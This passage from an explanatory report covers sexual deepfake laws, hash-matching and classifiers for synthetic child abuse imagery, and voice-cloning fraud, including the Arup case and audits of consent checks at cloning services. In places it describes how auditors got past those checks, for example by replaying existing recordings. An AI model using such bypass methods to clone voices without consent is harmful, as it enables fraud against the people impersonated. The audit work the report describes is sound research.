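Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret their results mainly as displacement. They compare the results with what happened after the US Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements soon closed, but within months advertisements increased and more people visited sites outside American jurisdiction. The new deepfake sites were also substantial. Website A's deepfake section received about 75,000 posts during the study, while Han and colleagues had counted fewer than 49,000 on MrDeepFakes from its start to late 2023.

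But the researchers did not track individual users, so they could not show that people had moved from MrDeepFakes. A "newly active" contributor was anyone who had not posted for two months, which could include returning members. Cuevas has also suggested that publicity about the law may have attracted new people to deepfakes, in which case the law would have increased the abuse rather than moved it elsewhere.

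The study counted posts and contributors but not viewers, although MrDeepFakes had drawn more than 1.5 billion views. Some people who only watched may have stopped when the site closed, but nobody knows whether the total audience for sexual deepfakes fell.

Deterrence has not been fully tested either. The data end in September 2025, before the first conviction, the domain seizures and the duty on platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The results therefore suggest that passing a criminal law was not enough to reduce activity on these sites, but they provide little evidence of what sustained prosecution could do. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Nearly 11,000 people contributed to Website A's deepfake section during the study. Even if only a small share of them lived in the United States,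 so few federal cases are publicly known that each contributor would have had little reason to worry about prosecution.

Reported cases in South Korea kept rising after the penalties increased, which could mean more abuse, less tolerance of it, or both. A national scandal over deepfakes on Telegram in August 2024 had encouraged victims to come forward, and the new law made more behaviour criminal.

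Deterrence probably works better on someone like Ruth's former colleague than on an anonymous regular on a deepfake forum. He has a job and a reputation to lose, and Ruth may guess who made the picture. If the threat of prosecution stops him, researchers have no post to count. So a law could prevent many such cases while activity on the forums continued to grow.

### Obstacles to prosecution

The police first have to identify the offender. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that while harassing a victim, Strahler also sent her messages pretending to be on her side, with sympathy and advice about her harassers. On 4chan most people post without a name, and posts disappear within days, so evidence may be gone before a victim knows it existed. Offenders on private messaging services can be equally hard to identify, though companies sometimes change their policies. In January 2025, police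 in Seoul said that data from Telegram, which had long ignored requests for user data, had helped them catch the leader of an abuse ring.

An identified offender may be in another country. Rotondo dismissed the Australian regulator's removal notice, saying he did not live in Australia. Website A's servers and domain records point to Belize, and its operators use several registrars and hosting companies, so it is unclear whose courts could order it to close. The CFake investigation shows that international cooperation can overcome these obstacles. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* attributes the operation's success partly to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with procedures for preserving, producing and seizing electronic evidence. But that site showed heads of state and film stars, and the authorities of the three countries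 that took part are unlikely to make the same effort for one private person, such as a bookkeeper.

Even at home, investigators have limited time. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts say these cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. Strahler's case began with a local police department and a county sheriff, who referred it to the FBI, and investigators had to deal with thousands of files. It makes sense for federal prosecutors to concentrate on people with many victims, but Court Watch doubts that the Act will do much about "more isolated and targeted" abuse by former boyfriends, classmates and colleagues. A single picture of Ruth is this kind of case, and a state prosecutor might take it if the state's law covers deepfakes.

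Many of the offenders are children. In 2024, 104 of the 682 suspects in South Korea were under 14, too young for criminal punishment there. In March 2026, two teenage boys in Pennsylvania received probation for making explicit AI images of their classmates, Newsday reports. Few people would want a long prison sentence for a 13-year-old, and a seven-year maximum is unlikely to deter a boy who thinks the picture is a prank and does not know he can go to prison for it. Schools may be able to do more than courts by explaining the law before anyone breaks it and acting quickly when somebody does.

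Free-speech law limits how far the United States can go in criminalising sexual deepfakes. Miers recounts that Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024 because of vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, then secured a few modest changes. The offence requires harm and exempts matters of public concern, which should help it survive a constitutional challenge. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld state laws with similar aims, but those cases involved real intimate pictures, and the courts relied partly on the victims' privacy. A deepfake reveals nothing true about a woman's body, so prosecutors would have to rely more on her dignity and the harm done to her.

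An American ban on private creation or possession would be harder to defend in court. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. A court might treat a deepfake of a real woman who never consented differently, but Congress avoided the question by covering only publication and threats. As a result, the police cannot use the federal offence against Ruth's former colleague while the picture is still only on his laptop.

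### What victims gain without deterrence

A prosecution can help the people an offender has already targeted, even if it deters nobody else. Strahler cannot easily harass the same women from prison. An American court that convicts someone of publishing a deepfake must order him to forfeit the material he distributed and any personal property he used to commit the crime, such as a phone or computer. It must also order restitution, which can cover lost income and the cost of therapy. None of this removes copies that other people have saved, and restitution is worth little if the offender has no money.

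A clear offence also helps victims before any trial. If Ruth lives in England, she can now report her former colleague as soon as she learns that he has made a sexual deepfake of her, without waiting for him to post it. The police do not need to work out whether an old harassment law applies. Companies that might otherwise treat sexual deepfakes as merely distasteful have a stronger reason to refuse business that involves them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro believe that Civitai tightened its policies in 2025 partly because it expected more scrutiny under the new law, but payment firms were also putting pressure on Civitai, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

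Criminal law gives victims little control, however, because prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. A civil penalty like Rotondo's goes to the government, not to the women he depicted. American victims have had a federal right to sue over real intimate images since 2022, but *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, says it is unsettled whether that right extends to deepfakes. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, was meant to give victims of deepfakes a clear right to sue. To sue, Ruth would still need evidence that her former colleague made the picture, and enough money to pay a lawyer until the court reached a decision.

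## Synthetic child abuse imagery, hash-matching and victim identification

Adults who appear in sexual deepfakes usually have to find the pictures themselves before anyone removes them. Long before image generators existed, companies and child-protection bodies had built a system that searches for sexual images of children on the victims' behalf. The system only recognises pictures that someone has already found, and a generator can produce any number of new ones.

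### How hash-matching works

US federal law requires companies to report child abuse imagery they become aware of, but not to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review a picture at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list. At the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. When an upload matches a hash on the list, the company reports it, and NCMEC passes the report to police where the offence seems to have happened.

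A photograph of a lighthouse can show how a perceptual hash works. Simple software could shrink the photograph to 16 grey squares, then write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Suppose the resulting code is 1011 0010 1110 0101. Someone then saves a smaller, compressed copy in which one square has become slightly darker than the average, so the copy's code is 1011 0010 1100 0101. The codes differ in one position, which makes the distance between them 1. If the software accepts any distance up to 2, it will match the copy to the original.

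A photograph of a bicycle might have the code 0110 1010 0011 1100, which differs from the lighthouse's in nine positions and doesn't match. But if every digit were decided by a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 480 comparisons. Raising the threshold to 4 would catch more heavily edited copies, but unrelated pictures would match about once in 26 comparisons.

Companies need much longer codes because they compare each upload with millions of entries. With 64 digits and a threshold of 8, two random codes would match only once in 3.6 billion comparisons, but about one innocent upload in 300 would still match an entry in a list of 12.1 million. A threshold of 4 would reduce that to about one in two million.

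Hash-matching is useful because people share the same pictures for years. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over two decades. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

Young people can also submit hashes of their own pictures, through NCMEC's Take It Down service or, in Britain, Report Remove. The British service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that a picture of them was fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these pictures may have come from ordinary editing software.

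### Why new images need a classifier

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, points out in Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026) that hash-matching misses newly generated pictures. The scans that British border officers run on travellers' phones have the same limit. The UK government acknowledges in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, that they detect only images already in the police database.

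Once analysts find and hash a synthetic picture, platforms can block copies of it as they would any other hashed picture. Hash-matching can therefore still limit the spread of popular synthetic pictures, but it does nothing about those that offenders make and keep for themselves.

Companies look for new images with classifiers, which estimate from a picture's content whether it shows abuse. Classifiers make more mistakes than strict hash matching. New abuse images are so rare among uploads that most of a classifier's flags can be wrong, as with deepfake detectors.

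Wrongly flagging an image can have serious consequences. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs a father took of his toddler for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Companies therefore need people to check what a classifier flags. They also need help building classifiers, because they can't freely collect illegal images for training. The IWF has legal permission to hold such images and helps companies develop safety tools.

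### Finding the child

An unfamiliar picture used to be a fairly good sign that investigators had a new victim to find. NCMEC's software sets aside the pictures it recognises so that staff can concentrate on newer ones, which may show a child who is still being abused. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to the police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

An unfamiliar picture may now be synthetic. Investigators who mistake a real picture for a synthetic one may leave a child with an abuser, while the opposite mistake may lead them to spend days looking for a child who does not exist. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) warns of both errors. IWF analysts no longer see obvious visual faults in most synthetic imagery, and they can often recognise a synthetic picture only because they know the child and know that the event in it never happened.

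Many synthetic pictures show children whom police have already identified. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, but offenders have fine-tuned models on the old pictures of her, so new abuse images of her can appear indefinitely. An investigator who doesn't recognise her could mistake a new picture for evidence that a young child is in danger today.

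A synthetic picture can also lead to a child in real danger. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of synthetic imagery in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Police who establish that a picture is synthetic must therefore still find out whether it shows a real child and who made it.

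There is less evidence that the number of synthetic pictures has already overwhelmed investigators. NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while companies sent 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. The true number of synthetic files is certainly higher, because staff can't recognise them all. Companies themselves flagged only about 11,000 files as AI-generated over the same three years. The IWF says the system risks being overwhelmed, and Britain's National Crime Agency has warned that the police cannot deal with the problem alone and want industry to stop it at source (Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

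### What the NCMEC figures count

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not concern synthetic abuse imagery.

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse images that Amazon found in training data | more than 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
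| Users generating or possessing synthetic abuse imagery | more than 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link with AI that NCMEC could not determine | more than 133,000 |

Amazon scanned material it planned to use for training, much of it from the public web, for copies of known abuse images. NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material* reports that the company over-reported to avoid missing anything, and that the company acknowledged this could produce many false positives. Amazon's reports are therefore weak evidence of how much synthetic imagery exists, or even of how many real abuse images were in the data.

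The reporting form added to the confusion. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, explains that companies could tick a single box for any connection with generative AI. A match with an old photograph in training data then looked the same as a newly generated picture. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80 per cent of AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse imagery.

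NCMEC also gives a narrower total of more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate synthetic imagery. It combines the three rows about users (7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports). This total is a better measure of misuse than 1.5 million, but about four-fifths of the 182,000 reports are about users applying AI to an existing file. The number that clearly involved finished synthetic imagery could be much smaller. However, some of the 133,000 unclear reports probably belong in the total, and no company can report what people generate on their own computers.

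The Amazon reports were of little use to the police. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, says Amazon supplied "very little to almost no information". Without knowing where a picture came from, NCMEC could not ask the website's host to remove it. Amazon said scans of training data could not provide the same detail as consumer services, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. In early 2026, however, NCMEC found that reports from Amazon and xAI had improved significantly, so at least some of the missing detail was available.

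### What the IWF figures count

The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts assess as realistic and illegal under British law. Its figures are smaller than NCMEC's and closer to a count of synthetic imagery itself. The 2024 totals below are calculated from its statement that the combined number of images and videos rose by 14 per cent in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
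| Reports containing synthetic imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |

From 2024 to 2025, reports rose by 154 per cent and videos by 26,385 per cent, while still images fell by about a third. The percentage for videos is so large partly because there were only 13 in 2024, but realistic video did go from rare to common within a year. Analysts placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

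Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the newest figures, which cover only still images. Analysts found 6,310 in six months, more than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for stills. If they continued to find them at the same rate for the rest of 2026, the year's total would be about 80 per cent above the 2024 total.

In figures published by Metro, the share of stills in category C, the least serious of the three legal categories, rose from 62 per cent in 2025 to 88 per cent in the first half of 2026. This suggests that the images are becoming less severe, although Metro writes that they are becoming more so. Category C includes nude pictures and sexualised poses, which can still devastate the children they show. Growing use of nudification tools could be one reason for the rise.

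None of these figures measures how much synthetic imagery exists. The IWF searches for material as well as taking reports, so its totals depend partly on where analysts look. Analysts record a picture as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates that it is, so they may count many convincing fakes as photographs. Known synthetic imagery remains a small part of the IWF's work, appearing in 491 (less than 0.2 per cent) of the 311,610 reports that the charity confirmed in 2025 as containing or linked to abuse imagery.

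### Keeping abuse images out of training data

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, included links to child abuse images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel used hash-matching and other software to find 3,226 suspected entries without needing to view the pictures himself. Outside organisations helped to verify the entries, confirming 1,008 as abuse images. Fewer than one in a million entries were suspect, but Thiel regarded the number as a minimum because hash-matching could find only known images that were still online.

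LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford. Removing the links keeps those images out of future models trained on the new version and stops developers from unknowingly downloading them. It does not change models already trained on the old version, and matching against lists can't find abuse images that nobody has identified.

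Removing every abuse image from the training data would not be enough either, because a model may be able to generate new ones by combining what it has learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful adult sexual material. Stability AI recognised this when it filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0. In 2024, developers including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to principles drawn up by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They promised to search their training data for abuse images, keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material, and evaluate models for child safety before releasing them. Amazon cites these principles in its report for 2025. The commitments are voluntary and do not bind offenders who fine-tune open models.

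### Testing models and banning tools made for abuse

In Britain, a developer who tested whether a model could produce child abuse imagery before releasing it could be committing a crime, because anyone who got the model to produce such a picture would have made an illegal image. A UK government policy paper says that developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked.

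The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows ministers to authorise organisations to run such tests. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The IWF has offered to act as an independent tester. Testing could be especially useful for open models, which developers can't repair after release. But the Act doesn't require testing, and ministers must make regulations before they can authorise it.

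The Act also covers tools for making abuse imagery. Synthetic abuse imagery was already illegal in Britain, but a model fine-tuned to produce it was not. The IWF had found one webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. Under the new offence, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies "a thing" for creating child abuse images faces up to five years in prison. People have a defence if they did not know, or have reason to suspect, what they had. A company that hosts other people's files is not liable if it removes such a tool promptly once it knows about it.

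The offence depends on a tool's purpose rather than its capabilities. The government says it will not criminalise AI developers whose products offenders misuse, so publishing a general-purpose open model remains legal even if someone can later adapt it. The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which also covers this material, is broader in that respect. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the new offence as not in force on 25 August 2026.

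### The law on wholly synthetic images

British prosecutors don't have to prove that the child in a picture exists. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any indecent image of a child that appears to be a photograph, and a 2009 law bans possession of certain drawings and animations. This makes convictions easier, but the police still need to know whether a real child needs rescuing.

In some countries, gaps in the law have obstructed investigators. In February 2025, police from 19 countries arrested 25 people in Operation Cumberland, an investigation into a group that distributed wholly AI-generated abuse imagery. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the lack of national laws had made the work "exceptionally challenging". When the IWF published its report in March 2026, the EU still had no uniform ban on such imagery. Its governments and parliament were negotiating one, and the governments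 wanted an exception for personal use.

Where only pictures of real children are illegal, an offender can also claim that a real photograph is synthetic. The IWF says such claims are limited so far, but experts expect more of them as synthetic images improve.

American law treats an altered picture of an identifiable child as child pornography. Wholly synthetic pictures have more protection because of *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor. The Court had previously allowed bans on child pornography because making it involved abuse, but it held that a virtual image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

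The government also defended the ban by arguing that virtual images could encourage abusers or help them groom children, and that convincing ones would make it harder to prosecute people for real ones. The Court rejected these as grounds for banning speech that was not obscene. On the prosecution argument, it reasoned that producers would switch to virtual images if they were good enough, rather than risk prosecution for abusing children. There is little sign of such a switch so far. The IWF confirmed 7 per cent more reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, although better detection could explain some of the rise.

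In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of child sexual abuse, whether or not the child exists. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a legal category of sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value. But the Supreme Court had ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people could possess obscene material in their own homes, which left unclear whether the government could punish private possession of these images.

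That question arose in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom police arrested in 2024. Prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion to make realistic abuse images of young children and sent one to a minor on Instagram. According to Techlicious, Meta reported the message to NCMEC, which led to a search of his devices. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring one to a minor. A district judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government appealed.

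On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* together protect possession of obscene virtual images at home. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026) notes that the decision concerns images that do not depict a particular child. It does not protect possession of synthetic images of a real child.

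The appeal did not affect the other three charges. Someone who generates an image at home also produces it, so prosecutors may often be able to bring a production charge instead, unless a court extends *Stanley* to production. Receiving such images can also be a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another federal appeals court rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity even when the children are fictional.

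People who want to ban private possession of synthetic images argue that viewing them makes abuse more likely. The IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 37 per cent of 5,171 users of abuse imagery reported having sought contact with a child after viewing it. But the respondents chose to take part, the survey was not about AI imagery, and it cannot show that viewing caused them to seek contact. According to the IWF, there is also no good evidence that synthetic images could give offenders a harmless substitute.

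The government's argument about prosecuting real abuse has become stronger since 2002. In *Ashcroft*, Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but left open whether Congress could regulate virtual images if technology one day made it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child. One judge in Anderegg's case wrote separately, accepting that precedent decided the outcome but saying courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). If the justices take up the question, the difficulty IWF analysts now have telling synthetic images from photographs will be important evidence.

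## Voice cloning and impersonation fraud

Voice cloning is a second test of whether developers can withhold a capability. Microsoft and Meta each withheld a voice model in 2023, and OpenAI restricted one in 2024. But from January 2023 anyone could clone a voice on a commercial website, and open models followed. Defenders have more options against voice fraud than against sexual deepfakes, because a fraudster gains nothing from a convincing voice until someone sends money or lets him into an account.

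### Withheld models and their substitutes

On 5 January 2023, Microsoft presented VALL-E, which could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second recording. The company published the method but not the weights. Meta announced Voicebox that June but withheld the model, citing the risk of misuse. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of speech, and limited it to a small group of partners.

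Withholding VALL-E barely delayed anyone, because the start-up ElevenLabs opened its cloning service to the public the same month. Within days, 4chan users had made celebrities' voices read out racist and violent texts. ElevenLabs responded by restricting cloning to paying customers, much as X later did with Grok's image functions. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a subscription cost as little as $5 a month and that the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 came from the same service.

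How long open models took to catch up depends on what counts as comparable. Tortoise, an open model from 2022, could already copy voices, but slowly. In September 2023, eight months after VALL-E, the company Coqui released XTTS, which needed only a few seconds of speech and worked in more than a dozen languages. Coqui closed four months later, but people could still download its model.

Outsiders could not compare XTTS with VALL-E directly because Microsoft had not released VALL-E's weights. VoiceCraft, an open model, came out in the same week as OpenAI's preview. Its developers tested it against XTTS and a version of VALL-E that outsiders had rebuilt from the paper, and reported that it did better than both. This suggests that open models lagged VALL-E by nearly 15 months, although Microsoft's original may have been better than the copy.

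Both estimates are longer than the 4.3 months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. By June 2024 Microsoft had also moved ahead again with another unreleased model, which *VALL-E 2* (2024) claimed matched human speech on two standard collections of recordings. Restrictions on images gave way when Stability AI published its weights, but fraudsters did not need to wait for an open voice model because a closed service with loose rules had already made voice cloning available.

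### How a few seconds of speech can be enough

VALL-E processes speech much as a chatbot processes text. A separate program, called a codec, converts a recording into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. It produces 75 groups of eight codes for each second, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. During training, the model receives a text and the beginning of a recording of it, and learns to predict the codes that come next.

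To imitate someone, the model takes the codes of the sample and the new text, and continues the sequence. Training recordings usually have a single speaker, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), which introduced VALL-E, notes that the model also preserves the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room.

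A model like VALL-E can copy a new speaker immediately from a sample of their voice, without the fine-tuning that an image generator may need. Filtering the training data is less useful than it was for nude pictures, because a speech model learns to imitate voices from ordinary recordings. A developer can instead offer only a fixed set of voices. In 2025, the French laboratory Kyutai published a speech model but withheld the component that turned a sample into a new voice.

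### Whether people recognise a cloned voice

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two recordings of each. In their first experiment, 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same" 83 per cent of the time. The median was 100 per cent for two real clips of one person and 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices.

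Another 300 listeners tried to tell real clips from synthetic ones. On average, they correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. At those rates, people who hung up whenever a voice sounded fake would still trust about four clones in ten and hang up on a third of genuine callers. The listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that keeping a suspicious caller talking may help a little.

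The listeners were judging strangers' voices. A mother may notice more when the caller claims to be her daughter, although crying and a bad line give her fewer cues. Earlier studies found accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent, but they used older generators.

Newer studies are no more encouraging about people's ability to detect cloned speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners were consistently biased towards calling clones human, though they called clones human no more often than real voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Software offers limited help during a call, because most detectors analyse a recording afterwards. Barrington and colleagues also note that monitoring every call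 would raise privacy concerns.

### Consent checks at commercial services

A cloning service can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined six services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four had no basic protection against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer.

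Descript's check worked best. Users had to record the speaker reading a specific consent statement, and a fraudster is unlikely to find a recording of that on YouTube. But the fraudster could clone the voice on a service with weaker checks and use the clone to read the statement. One company's check therefore depends partly on its competitors' checks, and someone running an open model can clone a voice without any company's approval.

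Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* cautions that the audit covered few companies, relied partly on self-reported information, and did not get answers from every company. These limits hardly affect the finding about the tick-boxes, because the researchers could see those for themselves.

At least one service seems to have improved little since then, although Descript had already shown that stronger safeguards were possible. *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students prepared for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, alleges that Speechify asks users to read a script but accepts a recording of different words, and that users could skip the script by uploading a file. The testers say they cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the message of the 2024 robocall. No court has tested these allegations.

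### The Arup transfer

The finance worker in Ofcom's example, who transferred £20 million after a deepfaked video call, worked in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024, the employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later by asking head office.

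The simplest check would have been for the employee to call the chief financial officer, before the video conference, on a number from the firm's own directory. That would probably have ended the fraud. The video conference could not confirm who was asking, however many familiar faces appeared on it, because the fraudsters had arranged it.

Police said the fake participants hardly interacted with the employee, so an unexpected question during the call might have exposed the fraud. This defence is weaker now that software can swap a face and voice live.

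Arup could have required a second person, who had not been on the call, to check with head office separately and approve the first transfer. The bank could also have held the first large payment to an unfamiliar account. Delay alone might not have been enough, since a three-day hold would have expired before the employee discovered the fraud. Someone at the bank or Arup would have had to use the time to check. Even a late check could have limited the loss. If the transfers were of equal size, stopping after the third would have cost Arup about HK$40 million instead of HK$200 million.

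Once the money had been transferred, the only option left was to freeze it. An FBI team that works with banks to do this tried to stop $1.16 billion in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze 58 per cent of it, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The $679 million it froze equalled about 3 per cent of all internet crime losses reported to the FBI that year. The team can act only on cases that reach it in time, so a week's delay would have made Arup's money much less likely to be frozen.

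Apart from the unexpected question, none of these checks requires anyone to judge whether a voice or face is real, so better cloning does not weaken them. They can still fail if staff skip them, which fraudsters encourage by claiming to be in a hurry or demanding secrecy.

### Reimbursement and voice passwords

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look more closely at who opens accounts, although the fraudster may still keep the money. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so they would not have helped a firm of Arup's size. Banks can also delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate.

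Employees who pay their firm's bills are likely targets of voice cloning fraud. A fraudster could copy a manager's voice from a conference video and use it to persuade an employee to pay a fake supplier. The firm's bank might then have to refund the money, but only if the firm is small enough to qualify.

A simpler remedy for banks that let customers log in by voice is to end voice login. In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice. A voice makes a poor password because people reveal it whenever they speak and can't change it after someone copies it. OpenAI recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts when it previewed Voice Engine, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that some financial institutions still accepted it. Approval through a banking app doesn't rely on the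 customer's voice, though a fraudster may still persuade the customer to give it.

### What the loss figures include

No official figure isolates losses from cloned voices. The FBI's 2025 total for complaints that mention AI also includes chatbots, fake profiles and synthetic video. The FTC counts all imposter scams together, as National Law Review's *FTC Asks Whether Platform Ad Tools Fuel Impersonation Scams* (2026) explains. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, counts payments that victims were tricked into making, whatever technology the fraudster used.

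| Source and year | What it counts | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| FBI, 2025 | AI-related calls from a "relative" in distress | more than $5 million |
| FTC, 2025 | All imposter scams | nearly $3.5 billion |
| UK Finance, 2024 | Payments that victims were tricked into making | £450.7 million |

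The American totals should not be added together, since the same victim can report to both agencies.

The FBI's distress-call figure comes closest to measuring voice cloning, but it is surely too low. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and people who still believe they heard their grandson won't mention it. Other victims may wrongly blame AI for a call from an ordinary impostor. Investment fraud, often promoted with synthetic celebrity endorsements, accounts for $632 million of the $893 million.

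A few large cases could also change the total for AI-related fraud substantially. In the FBI's 2025 figures, fraudsters who posed as executives or suppliers took $3 billion in business payments, of which only about $30 million was labeled as AI-related. One more case the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the AI-related amount.

Impersonation fraud was already growing before voice cloning became easy. Losses from imposter scams reported to the FTC nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, but more than half of the increase had happened by 2022. Voice cloning may have contributed to the later growth, but the totals can't show how much of it would have happened anyway.

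### American rules on impersonation

On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The ruling does not regulate cloning tools, and it is less clear whether it covers a person speaking live through voice-changing software. Fraudsters who call from abroad are hard to sue.

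The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since 1 April 2024, bans posing as a business or government agency and makes it easier for the FTC to recover money for victims. When it adopted the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for impersonation. The liability provision might have covered a cloning service that ignored obvious fraud. Critics called the provision overbroad, and the FTC dropped it in December 2024, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* (2026).

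The agency held a hearing on the remaining proposal in January 2025, but by September 2026 the rule still covered only impersonation of businesses and government. It therefore applied to a fraudster who used a cloned voice to pose as a bank manager but not to one who posed as a grandson, although both commit fraud under other laws.

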